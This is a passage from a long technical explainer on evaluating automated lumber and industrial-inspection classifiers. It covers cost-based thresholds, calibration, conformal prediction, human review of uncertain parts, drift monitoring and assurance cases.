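The Swedish research institute RISE designed its 2022 follow-up study to test automatic graders at working sawmills, with the graders' manufacturers taking part. It planned to compare each mill's own sorting rules with a common commercial standard, which would help separate the machine's performance from the choice of rules. RISE cautioned that such a study is a snapshot and can't determine which system is best for a particular mill.

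No published plant trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested a learned lumber grader on the scale of the Purdue study. Suppliers' announcements don't provide this evidence. Timber Processing's *Charles Ingram Lumber Goes With Goldeneye* reports that a South Carolina mill planned to install a newer, AI-powered Goldeneye in spring 2026, but gives no error rates. That scanner was for freshly sawn wood at a mill that cuts southern yellow pine, and it carries boards sideways, so the 92.22% from dry hardwood in 2017 is a poor guide to its accuracy.

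## Weighing savings and competitiveness against residual error

A classifier that makes fewer errors in a trial than the graders can still lose the mill money. Its errors may be more expensive, or the equipment may cost more than the avoided errors would have. The mill can check this by estimating the cost of inspecting one part under each method.

### The expected cost per part

For each possible mistake, the mill multiplies how often it happens by what it costs. It then adds up the results and includes the running costs:

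expected cost per part = Σ (*sᵢ* × *rᵢⱼ* × *cᵢⱼ*) + running costs / number of parts

Here *sᵢ* is the share of production whose true grade is *i*, *rᵢⱼ* is the share of those parts that get the wrong grade *j*, and *cᵢⱼ* is the cost of giving a grade-*i* part grade *j*. Running costs include wages for inspection and review, the purchase price spread over the machine's life, downtime, and upkeep such as new lamps and repeated tests.

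In the invented shadow trial of 2,000 boards, the classifier missed about 54 defective boards and rejected 70 good ones. The graders missed about 84 and rejected 60. Suppose the mill inspects a million boards a year, and each miss costs it $20 and each false reject $4. With invented running costs, the comparison looks like this:

| Cost per board | Graders | Classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Misses | $0.84 | $0.54 |
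| False rejects | $0.12 | $0.14 |
| Wages for grading and review | $0.15 | $0.05 |
| Equipment ($600,000 over ten years) | – | $0.06 |
| Extra downtime (40 hours a year at $1,500) | – | $0.06 |
| Upkeep, retraining and tests | – | $0.06 |
| Total | $1.11 | $0.91 |

The classifier would save $200,000 a year overall. Its residual errors would cost $680,000 a year, compared with $960,000 for the graders' errors now. That $280,000 reduction outweighs the extra $80,000 a year needed to run the classifier, but a manager who compared only running costs would keep the graders.

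Wages count as a saving only if the graders leave the payroll or take over work the mill would otherwise pay someone else to do. A faster line is a benefit only if the mill can saw and sell the extra boards. The extra speed can matter a great deal, since Lycken describes final grading as a bottleneck in many sawmills. Gazo and colleagues suggest that the largest benefit might come from finding boards that would earn a higher grade after trimming, but they didn't measure it.

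### Which assumptions matter

Most of these inputs are estimates, so the mill should vary them and see whether the conclusion changes:

| Changed assumption | Yearly saving |
|---|---:|
| None | $200,000 |
| A false reject costs $8 | $180,000 |
| The equipment lasts five years | $140,000 |
| Extra downtime is 120 hours | $80,000 |
| A miss costs $10 | $50,000 |
| The classifier avoids 0.7 misses per 100 boards, not 1.5 | $40,000 |
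| A miss costs $10 and the classifier avoids 0.7 per 100 boards | −$30,000 |

The figure of 0.7 is the lower end of the trial's 95% confidence interval, so a trial of 2,000 boards leaves the saving very uncertain, even though it clearly shows which method misses fewer defects. The saving depends much more on the cost of a miss than on the cost of a false reject, which hardly matters here because both methods reject about the same number of good boards. The classifier pays for itself only if a miss costs more than about $6.70, so the mill should put most of its effort into estimating the cost of a miss, perhaps from past complaints and returned loads.

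Whether the equipment saves money also depends on volume. A mill with 200,000 boards a year would pay $0.60 a board for the same equipment and upkeep, instead of $0.12. That is more than it could save on errors and wages combined, even if it employed no graders. An older study from Virginia Tech, *Adoption of Scanning Technology in the Secondary Wood Products Industry*, found that larger companies were the most likely to adopt automated lumber grading.

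### Setting the threshold from the costs

The same costs determine the best decision threshold. Let *F* be the cost of a false reject, *M* the cost of a miss and *p* the probability that a part is defective. Accepting the part has an expected cost of *pM*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Rejecting is cheaper when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which means

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

With *F* at $4 and *M* at $20, the threshold is 4/24, or about 0.17. The mill should therefore reject many boards that are probably good. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

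When there are several grades, the mill should choose the one with the lowest expected cost, which may not be the most probable one. Suppose a board has a 50% chance of being A, 30% of being B and 20% of being C. Grading an A as B costs $2, grading a B as A or a C as B costs $3, and grading a C as A costs $12. Grading the board as A has an expected cost of 0.3 × $3 + 0.2 × $12 = $3.30. Grading it as B has a lower expected cost, 0.5 × $2 + 0.2 × $3 = $1.60, even though A is the most probable grade.

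*F* and *M* are easy to get wrong. Elkan found that the costs published with a well-known set of loan data mistakenly made refusing a good customer more expensive than refusing a bad one. The bank lends nothing in either case, so its cash is the same. Elkan recommends recording the money that each outcome brings in, measured from the same baseline.

Suppose a mill sells each accepted board for $10, pays $30 to settle the claim if the board is defective, and sells each rejected board for chips at $2. A false reject costs $10 − $2 = $8. Accepting a defective board loses $20, while rejecting it would have brought in $2, so a miss costs $22 and the threshold is 8/(8 + 22), or 0.27. If the mill used the $30 claim as *M*, the threshold would be 0.21, and the mill would reject some boards that would earn more on average if accepted.

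The cost of a miss also depends on whether a later inspection catches it. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) describes a line where a second inspection can catch misses but false rejects go straight to waste. If a later check at the mill caught 80% of missed boards, at a loss of $3 each, *M* would fall to 0.8 × $3 + 0.2 × $22 = $6.80, and the threshold would rise to 0.54.

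### When the scores are not probabilities

The formula works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of parts with a score of 0.2 are defective, and so on for other scores. A classifier trained on equal numbers of good and defective boards will overstate the risk on a line where defects are rare. Expressed in odds, Elkan's correction multiplies the classifier's odds of a defect by the odds in production and divides by the odds in the training set.

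For example, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If half the training boards were defective and 1% of production boards are, the corrected odds are 9 × (1/99), or 1 to 11. The board has about an 8% chance of being defective, so the mill with a threshold of 0.27 should accept it. The correction assumes only the frequency of defects has changed, not the appearance of good or defective boards.

If the scores rank boards well but aren't reliable probabilities, the mill can calculate the total cost at many thresholds on a validation set and choose the cheapest. The validation set needs plenty of boards. When Sportelli and colleagues chose thresholds for their hazelnut classifier on different splits of the data, the best threshold ranged from 0.42 to 0.78. They warn against treating these values as universal settings for industry.

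Their thresholds maximised balanced accuracy, which also implies a cost ratio. Balanced accuracy weights both error rates equally, so maximising it on a line where 1% of parts are defective amounts to assuming that a miss costs 99 times as much as a false reject. A plant that hasn't worked out its costs may have made this assumption without knowing it.

### When the less accurate classifier is cheaper

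In Vieira's test on 94 images from the Brazilian mill, the support vector machine (SVM) graded 87.2% correctly and k-nearest neighbours (KNN) 79.8%. Each made ten upgrade errors of one step, such as grading a B as A. The SVM also passed two C boards as A. KNN passed none, but made nine downgrade errors of one step. Let *u* be the cost of a one-step upgrade, *d* the cost of a one-step downgrade and *t* the cost of passing a C board as A:

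SVM: 10*u* + 2*t*

KNN: 10*u* + 9*d*

KNN is cheaper if 2*t* is more than 9*d*, meaning that passing a C board as A costs more than 4.5 times as much as a one-step downgrade. If a downgrade loses the mill $2, the break-even point is $9. The real cost could easily be higher, because a buyer of clear wood can use only small parts of a C board. KNN would then be the better choice despite its lower accuracy.

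The break-even point of 4.5 downgrades depends on just two C boards that the SVM passed as A. If it had graded one of them correctly, the break-even point would have been nine. The test had only ten C images, so the SVM's true rate of passing C boards as A could be anywhere from 3% to 56%. The calculation also uses the same cost for every one-step upgrade, though grading a C as B may not cost the same as grading a B as A.

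The mix of grades matters as well. In the test, 40% of the images were A, 49% B and 11% C. If the mill's production were 70% A, 25% B and 5% C, and the error rates within each grade stayed the same, the errors per 10,000 boards would be:

| | SVM | KNN |
|---|---:|---:|
| One-step upgrades | 513 | 509 |
| C passed as A | 100 | 0 |
| One-step downgrades | 0 | 1,138 |

The break-even point rises to about 11 downgrades because the mill now has more A boards for KNN to undervalue and fewer C boards for the SVM to pass.

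The shift can be far larger when defects are rare. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared models that look for defects in drone photographs of power lines in *Beyond Balanced Accuracy*. They calculated the break-even ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost, at which one model becomes cheaper than another. If neither model leaves any items undecided, this ratio is proportional to the number of good items per defective one, which was about 1.6 in their test set. If defects were a hundred times rarer in the field, that number would be about 263, and a break-even ratio of 5 in the test would become about 800.

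Zhang and colleagues also include the cost of items that a model declines to judge. One model had a miss rate of zero but left 20% of the defective items undecided. It was the cheapest when the analysis treated manual review as free. A supplier's cost estimate should therefore show how many parts the classifier sends for manual review and what the reviewers' time costs.

A mill may not know its costs exactly, but it can often give a plausible range. Suppose it is confident that passing a C board as A costs between 6 and 15 times as much as a downgrade. With the test's mix of grades, KNN is cheaper across the whole range. With the production mix, the cheaper classifier changes at a ratio of about 11, so the mill needs a better cost estimate before it chooses. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) develops scores for this situation, which average how much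 more a classifier's decisions cost than the best possible ones over only the plausible range of cost ratios.

### Does 80% accuracy make a sawmill more competitive?

Roder and colleagues conclude from their 2023 study of the Brazilian images that the accuracy they achieved supports industrial use and would help cut costs and improve competitiveness. Their best balanced accuracy was about 0.80, so the network misgraded about one image in five, averaged across grades.

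The paper gives no prices, wages or equipment costs. It also has no confusion matrix, so a reader can't tell whether the errors are mostly upgrades or downgrades. At a balanced accuracy of 0.80, a mill with equal numbers of each grade would misgrade 20% of its boards. Those errors would cost an average of $0.40 a board if they were all downgrades costing $2 each, but $2 a board if they were all upgrades costing $10 each.

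The claim has reasonable support, though. Roder and colleagues point out that small and medium-sized mills in developing countries usually still rely on human graders, who tire during long shifts of repetitive work. In the Swedish and American tests described earlier, graders working at line speed graded only 31% to 61% of boards correctly. Vieira notes that the few commercial grading systems required a high investment, while camera systems were getting cheaper. The equipment for a system built around an ordinary camera costs little, so the system could pay for itself with fairly modest accuracy.

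More consistent grading might also attract customers. Lycken cites a 1999 study by Weinfurter and Hansen, who interviewed 62 employees of 13 mills and 13 customers. The wood buyers ranked accurate and consistent grading as the most important of 23 aspects of lumber quality.

The study still can't show that the network would grade better than the people it replaced, because the mill's own graders supplied the reference grades. The human accuracy figures from Sweden and the United States can't provide that comparison either, because they were measured on whole boards, under other grading rules and against stricter references. The network could quite possibly save this mill money, but the paper doesn't provide evidence that it would.

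To support the claim, the researchers would need to run a shadow trial at the mill in which an independent panel judged whole boards, report every type of error for both the network and the graders, and combine the results with the mill's prices and running costs. To support a claim about competitiveness, they would also need to compare the mill with others. If rivals install similar systems, competition may force mills to pass much of the saving on to buyers, although a mill without such a system could then fall behind.

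### Economic results from mills and factories

*Machine grading of lumber* reports that the North American industry was reluctant to adopt research on machine grading without clear evidence that it would be profitable. Such evidence is still scarce for learned classifiers. No published study seems to have compared a mill's accounts before and after it installed one. The available figures come from tests of older systems, companies' own estimates, simulations and suppliers.

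The best measurements come from Lycken's test at a Swedish sawmill. As in the run described earlier, the automatic system outperformed manual grading in a second run, achieving 87% to 92% of the possible value compared with 82% to 88%. But these gains don't equal extra income, because Lycken's measure counts both overvalued and undervalued boards as losses, and correcting an overvalued board lowers the invoice.

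In the red oak study by Kline and colleagues, the scanner's grades made the boards worth 5% less than the professional inspector's grades did, while the line graders had overvalued them by 20%. A mill that switched from line graders to the scanner would have invoiced about a fifth less for the same wood. Buyers had been overpaying by most of that difference, so the more accurate method would have saved them money at the mill's expense.

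A US mill later reported a similar result in Timber Processing's *Dempsey Wood Products Upgrades Planer Mill With USNR*. The grade of one decking product went down after the mill upgraded its automatic grader. The new grader detected tiny patches missed by the planer that human graders normally wouldn't see. The mill also increased production because the new arrangement could handle longer boards.

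Buyers of scanners often care more about speed and labour than accuracy. *Analys av värdeoptimeringen i justerverket* (Lönnqvist, 2013), a student thesis, describes a Swedish pine mill at Rörvik that installed camera grading in 2008. The company's calculations suggested that the extra capacity alone would make the investment profitable. In Woodworking Network's *Scanner cuts labor at flooring mill*, the head of a US flooring mill estimated that labour savings alone would pay for a scanner in 16 months. Both estimates come from companies that had decided to buy.

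Lönnqvist also used the Rörvik system's software and images of 1,000 pieces of timber to simulate changes to the grading rules. Allowing larger knots in one grade raised the value of one board size by 105 Swedish kronor per cubic metre. If customers then paid 10% less for that grade, the gain fell to 34 kronor. A mill can therefore overestimate the benefit of new rules if it assumes that buyers will pay the same price. Lönnqvist found that final grading and trimming raised the timber's value by 40% to 63%, but that increase is relative to the value before grading, not to what human graders would have achieved.

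Estimates of the money lost to errors are easier to find than measured savings, but they give only an upper limit on what a machine can save. Lycken calculated that cutting 1 cm too much off each board could cost a mill 60,000 to 120,000 kronor a year, because some boards would fall below a standard length and lose another 29 cm. FPInnovations, a Canadian forest research organisation, estimated that a mill sawing 10 million board feet a year could earn an extra $500,000 to $700,000 by eliminating all errors at the stations that trim boards to width and length. However, it judged that optimisation equipment at those stations would not pay for itself within two years, because the technology of the time couldn't recognise defects in appearance.

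Figures from other industries need the same caution. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) puts a factory's exposure to faults at about €50,000 a day and calls even a moderate improvement in detection "economically decisive". The figure is a projection and doesn't subtract the cost of false alarms or equipment. The paper identifies two plausible sources of savings. Cameras can inspect the whole carpet at speeds where people see only part of it, and they can find a fault during weaving, before the factory spends money on gluing.

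Suppliers' claims are the weakest evidence. In *Going Against the Grain*, an article on Nvidia's website, Kontzer quotes a manager at the scanner company Lucidyne as saying that customers' packs of lumber are within 2% of grade. Nvidia supplies the scanner's chips. The article doesn't give the measurement method, the scanner's price, or the scanner's effect on a mill's profits.

### Losses that an average hides

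An average cost per board can hide a small chance of a ruinous loss. Suppose one missed defect in a million causes an accident that costs the mill $5 million, equal to 25 years of the savings in the first example. This adds only $5 to the average cost of a miss. But the classifier in that example misses 27,000 defective boards a year, so the chance of such an accident is about 2.7% a year, or 42% over 20 years.

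The graders in that example miss 42,000 boards a year, so they would be a greater risk than the classifier if their misses were as dangerous as its misses. But a classifier might miss fewer small knots and more deep cracks, so the mill should compare the two methods on dangerous defects separately. It can't measure the chance of an accident in a trial of 2,000 boards, so it has to rely on accident records or engineering estimates, and it may also need insurance.

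Errors can also cost more when they occur together. A grader who gets 10% of every shipment wrong stays within the hardwood sales code's 80% limit, so no shipment is returned. A classifier might instead make no errors on boards from four suppliers but misgrade half the boards from a fifth. If the mill buys equally from all five and ships each supplier's boards separately, the average error rate is still 10%, but one shipment in five is returned. A cost per board calculated from the average would not reflect these returns, so the mill should also estimate the cost of a bad batch.

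### Who pays for each error

Downgrade errors cost the mill money directly, but upgrade errors cost it money only if the customer complains or buys elsewhere next time. A calculation based on the mill's own accounts can therefore greatly understate the cost of upgrade errors.

In the earlier example, the mill sold accepted boards for $10, paid $30 for each defective one and got $2 for each rejected one. If only one customer in ten claimed the $30, the average payment would fall to $3. The mill would then earn $7 from accepting a board it knew to be defective and $2 from rejecting it, so the most profitable policy would be to accept everything. Elkan notes that this kind of absurd policy results when a wrong decision costs less than the right one. Customers would be losing $30 on each defective board, and the mill would probably soon lose their business.

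A mill can calculate the classifier's savings twice, once with its own costs and once with everyone's. If the classifier saves money only in the first calculation, at least part of the saving comes from customers. A contract can move some of the cost of misgrading back to the mill, for example with a refund for every misgraded board the buyer finds.

Structural timber raises a more serious problem because a missed defect may endanger someone who lives in the building years later and had no part in the sale. The mill shouldn't trade that person's safety against a few dollars of wood. It should set a maximum miss rate for defects that weaken the timber, then choose the cheapest threshold that meets it. The European standard for strength-graded timber also has a cost matrix for grading errors, which doesn't depend on a particular mill's losses.

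## Human review of uncertain parts and checks after release

With a single threshold, the classifier classifies every board, including those on which it is little more accurate than chance. A mill can instead use it only for the clear cases and have a person inspect the rest. The share of boards that the classifier handles is called its coverage.

### Two thresholds instead of one

The line accepts boards that score below a lower threshold, rejects those above an upper one, and sends the rest to a reviewer. Costs determine both thresholds. Let *R* be the cost of a review, with *p*, *M* and *F* again standing for the chance of a defect and the costs of a miss and a false reject. If reviewers never make mistakes, accepting a board is cheaper than reviewing it when *pM* < *R*, and rejecting it is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*F* < *R*. With *M* at $20, *F* at $4 and *R* at $0.50, the line should accept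 boards with *p* below 0.025 and reject those with *p* above 0.875.

Reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the band. If they miss 20% of defective boards, a review costs $0.50 plus 0.2 × $20 × *p*. The lower threshold barely changes, to about 0.03, but the upper one falls to 0.44. Above that, review isn't worth paying for because the reviewer might pass a defective board.

When there are several grades, the reviewer can be asked to choose between just two of them. *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (2026) describes a system for semiconductor wafers that shows the engineer two candidate classes when the uncertainty is between those two, and otherwise asks for a full review. A mill could similarly ask its reviewer only whether a borderline board is grade A or B.

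### Error against coverage

Sending more boards to review should lower the error rate among those the classifier still decides. A risk–coverage curve plots that error rate against the share of boards the classifier decides.

Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing*, trained a network to choose when to abstain by giving it an extra output for abstaining. Training resembles a bet in which the network divides a stake among the classes and the extra output. The part on the correct class comes back multiplied by a number *k*, and the part on the extra output comes back unchanged. The researchers proved that with *C* classes, *k* should lie between 1 and *C*, because the best policy is always to abstain when *k* is below 1 and never to abstain when it is above *C*.

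When a neural network abstained on 10% of 266,170 reports about medical devices, its error rate on the rest fell by 48%. If abstaining did not change its other predictions, that 10% contained about 53% of the errors it would otherwise have made. Inspection cameras produce images rather than reports, so the relationship between abstention and error rate could be quite different for them.

A cautious rule can also send nearly everything to review. In the steel-surface study described earlier, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya accepted the network's classification only if its top score was at least 0.90 and at least 0.10 above the second. Only 33 of the 270 test images met this rule (12.22% coverage), and the network classified all 33 correctly. With so few accepted images, an error rate of about 10% is still plausible. The second condition has no effect, because the scores add up to 1 and a top score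 of at least 0.90 is always at least 0.80 above the next.

The network was also right on all 223 images that scored between 0.60 and 0.90, and both of its errors were among the 14 that scored below 0.60. A threshold of 0.60 would have raised coverage to 95% without adding an error, but it would need to be confirmed on new images.

### Calibrating the scores

The steel network's scores were too low, averaging 0.80 in a group where every answer was right. Platt scaling corrects this kind of mismatch. It uses images with known grades to fit two numbers, *a* and *b*, and converts each score *s* to a probability *p*:

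ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* ln(*s* / (1 − *s*))

In *Beyond CLIP*, Megahed and Chen (2026) tested Platt scaling on five inspection tasks with three models that need only a few example images. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for defective, 0 for good). Platt scaling improved the score in 13 of the 15 combinations of task and model.

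On metal pans, though, calibration made CLIP, a general model trained on pairs of images and text, miss many more defects. CLIP ranked the pans almost perfectly, with an ROC area of 0.999. At a threshold of 0.5, however, its accuracy fell from 0.910 before calibration to 0.641 afterwards. After calibration, it accepted 28 of the 39 defective pans. Only ten labelled images per class were available to serve as both examples and calibration data. A plant should therefore measure its error rates again after any recalibration.

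The calibration sets had equal numbers of good and defective images, so a plant where defects are rare still needs the correction for defect frequency described earlier.

Other measures of uncertainty can be just as unreliable on small samples. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues designed their shaver inspection to send ambiguous units to a person. In the test with 16 images, the estimated uncertainty for one type of classifier was zero throughout. They attribute this to the estimation method and the small test.

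### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction compares each new part with past ones and offers a guarantee about the result. A mill would use it like this:

1. Set aside calibration boards that have reference grades and played no part in training.
2. Give each one a strangeness score, such as 1 minus the classifier's score for the correct grade.
3. Try each possible grade on a new board. Count the calibration boards at least as strange as the new board would be with that grade, add 1, and divide by the number of calibration boards plus 1. The result is a p-value.
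4. Keep every grade whose p-value is above the chosen error rate, *ε*.

Suppose there are 99 calibration boards and *ε* is 5%. If three of them are at least as strange as the new board would be if graded "defective", the p-value is 4% and the method rules that grade out. If eight are, the p-value is 9% and the method does not rule it out.

Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) turn this into a rule for review in *Classification with Reject Option*. The classifier decides only if exactly one grade remains. A person should review the board if both "good" and "defective" remain, because it is ambiguous, or if neither remains, because it is unlike the calibration boards.

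The guarantee is that the remaining grades include the correct one at least 1 − *ε* of the time, whatever the classifier. The error rate among the boards it decides can be higher. A result with both grades is never wrong and an empty one always is, so

error rate among decided boards = (*ε* − share with no grade) / share with one grade

If *ε* is 5%, 1% of boards have no grade left and 50% have exactly one grade left, the error rate among decided boards is 8%. The formula is exact only if the method receives each board's true grade before the next board arrives. With a fixed calibration set, it is an approximation.

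The guarantee also applies on average across all boards, not to each grade separately, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows. If 1% of boards are defective and *ε* is 1%, the method could get every defective board wrong and still meet its guarantee. Calibrating each grade separately solves this but requires enough defective boards. With *n* calibration boards in a grade, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so ruling out "defective" at 1% requires at least 99 defective boards. With fewer, the line could never accept a board automatically.

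*Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection with Statistical Guarantees* (Shen and Liu, 2025) uses a related method to set the threshold for marking defective pixels on steel. Applied to missed boards, the method requires (misses + 1)/(*n* + 1) to be no more than the target. With *n* = 200 defective boards and a target of 2%, the threshold may allow up to three misses. This controls the average miss rate over many such calibrations, so a particular mill could exceed the target. For three misses in 200, the exact method used earlier for sample sizes gives an upper limit of about 3.8% on the miss rate.

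These guarantees assume that the calibration boards and the new boards are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the boards is equally likely. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats this as a formal description of a stable process. A new lamp, a new species or a rise in the share of defective boards breaks the assumption. In the medical study, the guarantee failed both when the images changed and when the mix of classes changed.

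### The reviewers' load

At 240 boards a minute, a line inspects 14,400 boards an hour. If 10% go to review and each takes five seconds, the reviewers have 14,400 × 0.10 × 5 / 3,600 = 2 hours of work every hour. If they spend 80% of their time at the screen, the mill needs three reviewers. It would need 22 if it sent 87.78% of boards to review, the share of images that the steel-surface rule sent.

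Factory workers took roughly five seconds per image in an experiment at Siemens (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*). Checking all four sides of a board may take longer.

Uncertain boards also tend to arrive together. If a wet batch doubles their share to 20%, 2,880 boards an hour need review, but three people can handle only 1,728. After half an hour, 576 boards are waiting. Unless the mill has space to hold them or a rule for slowing the line, the reviewers will have to rush.

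### How well people review

People miss more defects when defects are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. People could tell rare targets from the background about as well as common ones, but they wanted more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The shift in how much evidence people wanted was larger when they learned after every trial whether they had been right. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

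A reviewer who receives only uncertain boards sees a much higher share of defects than someone watching the whole line, so should be less prone to this effect. An auditor checking accepted boards sees hardly any defects, so should be more prone to it.

Showing reviewers the classifier's verdict can also cause errors. Senoner and colleagues gave one group of Siemens workers the classifier's score for each product, and another group the score plus a heat map:

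| | Score only | Score and heat map | Classifier alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Wrong verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Correct verdicts overruled | 6.5% | 1.4% | – |

Workers who saw only the score found fewer defects than the classifier did by itself. No group worked without the classifier, so the experiment can't show whether seeing its output made people better or worse at finding defects.

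The heat map's benefit may not carry over to other tasks. In a parallel experiment, radiologists found 90.4% of lung lesions with or without the heat map, and those who had it overruled slightly fewer of the wrong verdicts (50.8%, compared with 57.7% for those without it). A mill should test its reviewers with the display it plans to use, and include boards on which the verdict or the heat map is wrong. The mill can also hide the verdict on a random sample of boards to see whether reviewers decide differently.

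### Why misses are hard to see after release

A false reject stays in the plant, where someone can recheck it, but a missed defect ships with the good parts. In the earlier example, with 1% defective parts and a 5% miss rate, about 0.05% of accepted parts are defective. An audit of 1,000 accepted parts would include 0.5 defective parts on average. An auditor who overlooked nothing would find at least one defective part only 39% of the time, and an auditor who missed three defects in ten would find at least one 30% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding one, an auditor who overlooked nothing would have to check about 6,000 parts.

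Auditing more of the borderline boards finds more missed defects for the same work. Suppose 100,000 accepted boards include 50 defective ones, of which 40 are among the 5,000 with scores closest to the threshold. An audit of 800 borderline boards and 200 chosen at random from the rest would find about six defective boards on average. But even if all 200 were good, as many as 1.5% of the other 95,000 boards, or about 1,400, could be defective. The mill therefore learns little about defective boards that the classifier accepted confidently, unless it combines the random samples from many months.

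The mill can check the system more quickly with boards it knows are defective. It marks them, sends them down the line every shift and removes them afterwards. Because the correct result is known, a single pass tests the lamps, camera, classifier and gate together. The test is biased because the boards contain only defects the mill already knows about, so a classifier can do well on them while missing others.

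Adding items with known defects can also help reviewers stay alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding displays with known targets, followed by feedback, raised the share of the other targets that the students found. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind appeared in the added displays, so extra boards with knots may not help reviewers find cracks. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

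Customer returns can reveal defects that nobody at the mill thought to look for. But they arrive late, include only defects that a customer noticed and minded, and don't show false rejects. Returns might fall because grading improved or because the customer was less demanding. To learn from a return, the mill has to trace the board to its image and score. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* recommends logging the class, location and confidence of every detected defect, but tracing a missed defect also requires records of the accepted boards.

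### Two production lines that drifted

*Trimming the Risk* (Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2024) describes two inspection systems, one for the printing on popsicle sticks and one for glass bottles. Both had F1 scores above 93% in validation, but their performance fell after installation.

| | Stick prints | Glass bottles |
|---|---:|---:|
| What changed | Damaged ink dispenser smudged the prints | Different ambient light and a new defect |
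| F1 in production | 45.7% | 76.6% |
| Errors stopped by a confidence filter, validation | 39% | 41% |
| Errors stopped by the same filter, production | 30% | 7% |
| F1 in production after retraining on all images | 48.8% | 71.4% |
| F1 in production after retraining on selected images | 59.7% | 79.1% |

The researchers collected the production images after performance had dropped, so the figures show how severe drift can be, not how common it is.

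The confidence filter removed images with low scores, much as a review rule would. On the bottles, it missed 93% of the errors because the network gave high confidence scores to images of a defect that was absent from its training data. Sending low-scoring images to a person would have given little protection.

The retraining used the network's own predictions as labels. For the bottles, this made performance worse, and the F1 score on the original validation images also fell, from 93.3% to 80.2%. Abbassi and colleagues then added a second filter, which removed images unlike the training images. This helped, but neither network's production score returned to 90%, the validation score the engineers required before deployment. The gains may also be overstated, because some of the production images used for scoring had been used for retraining. Before retraining, a plant should check for faults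 such as a damaged dispenser or a badly set camera.

### Control charts and stopping rules

A control chart plots a measurement over time against two limits, usually three standard deviations above and below its normal average. In the example with a 5% miss rate, the line rejects 2.93% of parts. For samples of 1,000 independent parts, the limits for this rejection rate are about 1.3% and 4.5%.

A chart of the reject rate is useful for spotting false rejects but almost blind to misses. If the miss rate in this example rose from 5% to 50%, the reject rate would fall only to 2.48%, well inside the limits. Larger samples give narrower limits, but ordinary differences between batches would then set off frequent alarms. The mill therefore needs other charts as well:

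- the brightness, sharpness and colour of a fixed target;
- the average score and the share of boards sent to review;
- the share of verdicts that reviewers overturn;
- conformal p-values for boards with known grades, which spread evenly between 0 and 1 while the process is stable.

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not necessarily that the classifier is failing. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that two standard shift detectors raised an alarm on every task, whether or not the shift seriously damaged the predictions. On the bottle line, the network correctly classified 58% of the images that the filter removed as unfamiliar.

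False alarms are a practical problem too. With limits of three standard deviations, about one point in 370 falls outside by chance if the measurements follow a normal distribution. Ten charts with hourly points over two eight-hour shifts would give a false alarm every two or three days. Most alarms should therefore lead to an extra run of known defective boards and a larger audit. The line should stop at once only for clearer signs of trouble:

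- it accepts a known defective board that it has reliably rejected before;
- the fixed target falls outside the tested range, or several images in a row are unusable;
- someone finds a dangerous defect in an accepted board;
- the space for boards awaiting review is full.

After a stop, the mill should hold and reinspect every board inspected since the last successful check. If the mill runs 240 boards a minute and checks the classifier with known boards every two hours, that could be 28,800 boards. More frequent checks take a little time each shift but leave far fewer boards to hold and reinspect after a failure.

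### Which changes call for which tests

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Same type of lamp, or a cleaned lens | Fixed target and known defective boards |
| New camera or type of lamp | The same boards past the old and new equipment, then the full error table, calibration and thresholds |
| New species or supplier | Error table and calibration for that group, with grading by hand until it passes |
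| Different share of defective boards | Calibration and thresholds |
| Retraining | Full acceptance test on fresh boards, checks on each supplier and species, calibration, and a short shadow trial |
| Supplier's model update | The same as for retraining, with the old version in use until the new one passes |
| New threshold | Error rates on boards that played no part in choosing it |
| New reviewers or display | Reviewers' test with known defective boards |

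A supplier's update is the easiest of these to overlook, because nothing in the mill has to change. One of the models that Megahed and Chen tested runs on its supplier's servers, and they recorded its version number (1.13.0) so that others could repeat the work. A mill's contract should forbid unannounced updates. The mill can also run the same stored images through the classifier every day. If their scores change by more than rounding, someone has probably changed the software.

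## What standards and regulators require

Mills that grade boards for appearance can mostly decide which tests to run before relying on a classifier, but mills that sell structural timber have much less choice because a wrongly graded board could weaken a building.

Regulators and standards bodies can approve a system using a fixed test or an assurance case. A fixed test sets the sample, the measurements and the pass mark in advance. It treats every supplier alike, but covers only the failures its writers expected. An assurance case is a written argument that divides an overall claim about a system into smaller claims and links each to evidence. It can deal with a new kind of system, but a careless author can leave out unfavourable evidence. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the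 aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because of a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway.

### An assurance case for a board grader

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building assurance cases for machine learning. They designed it for autonomous systems such as self-driving vehicles, but its six stages also suit an inspection line.

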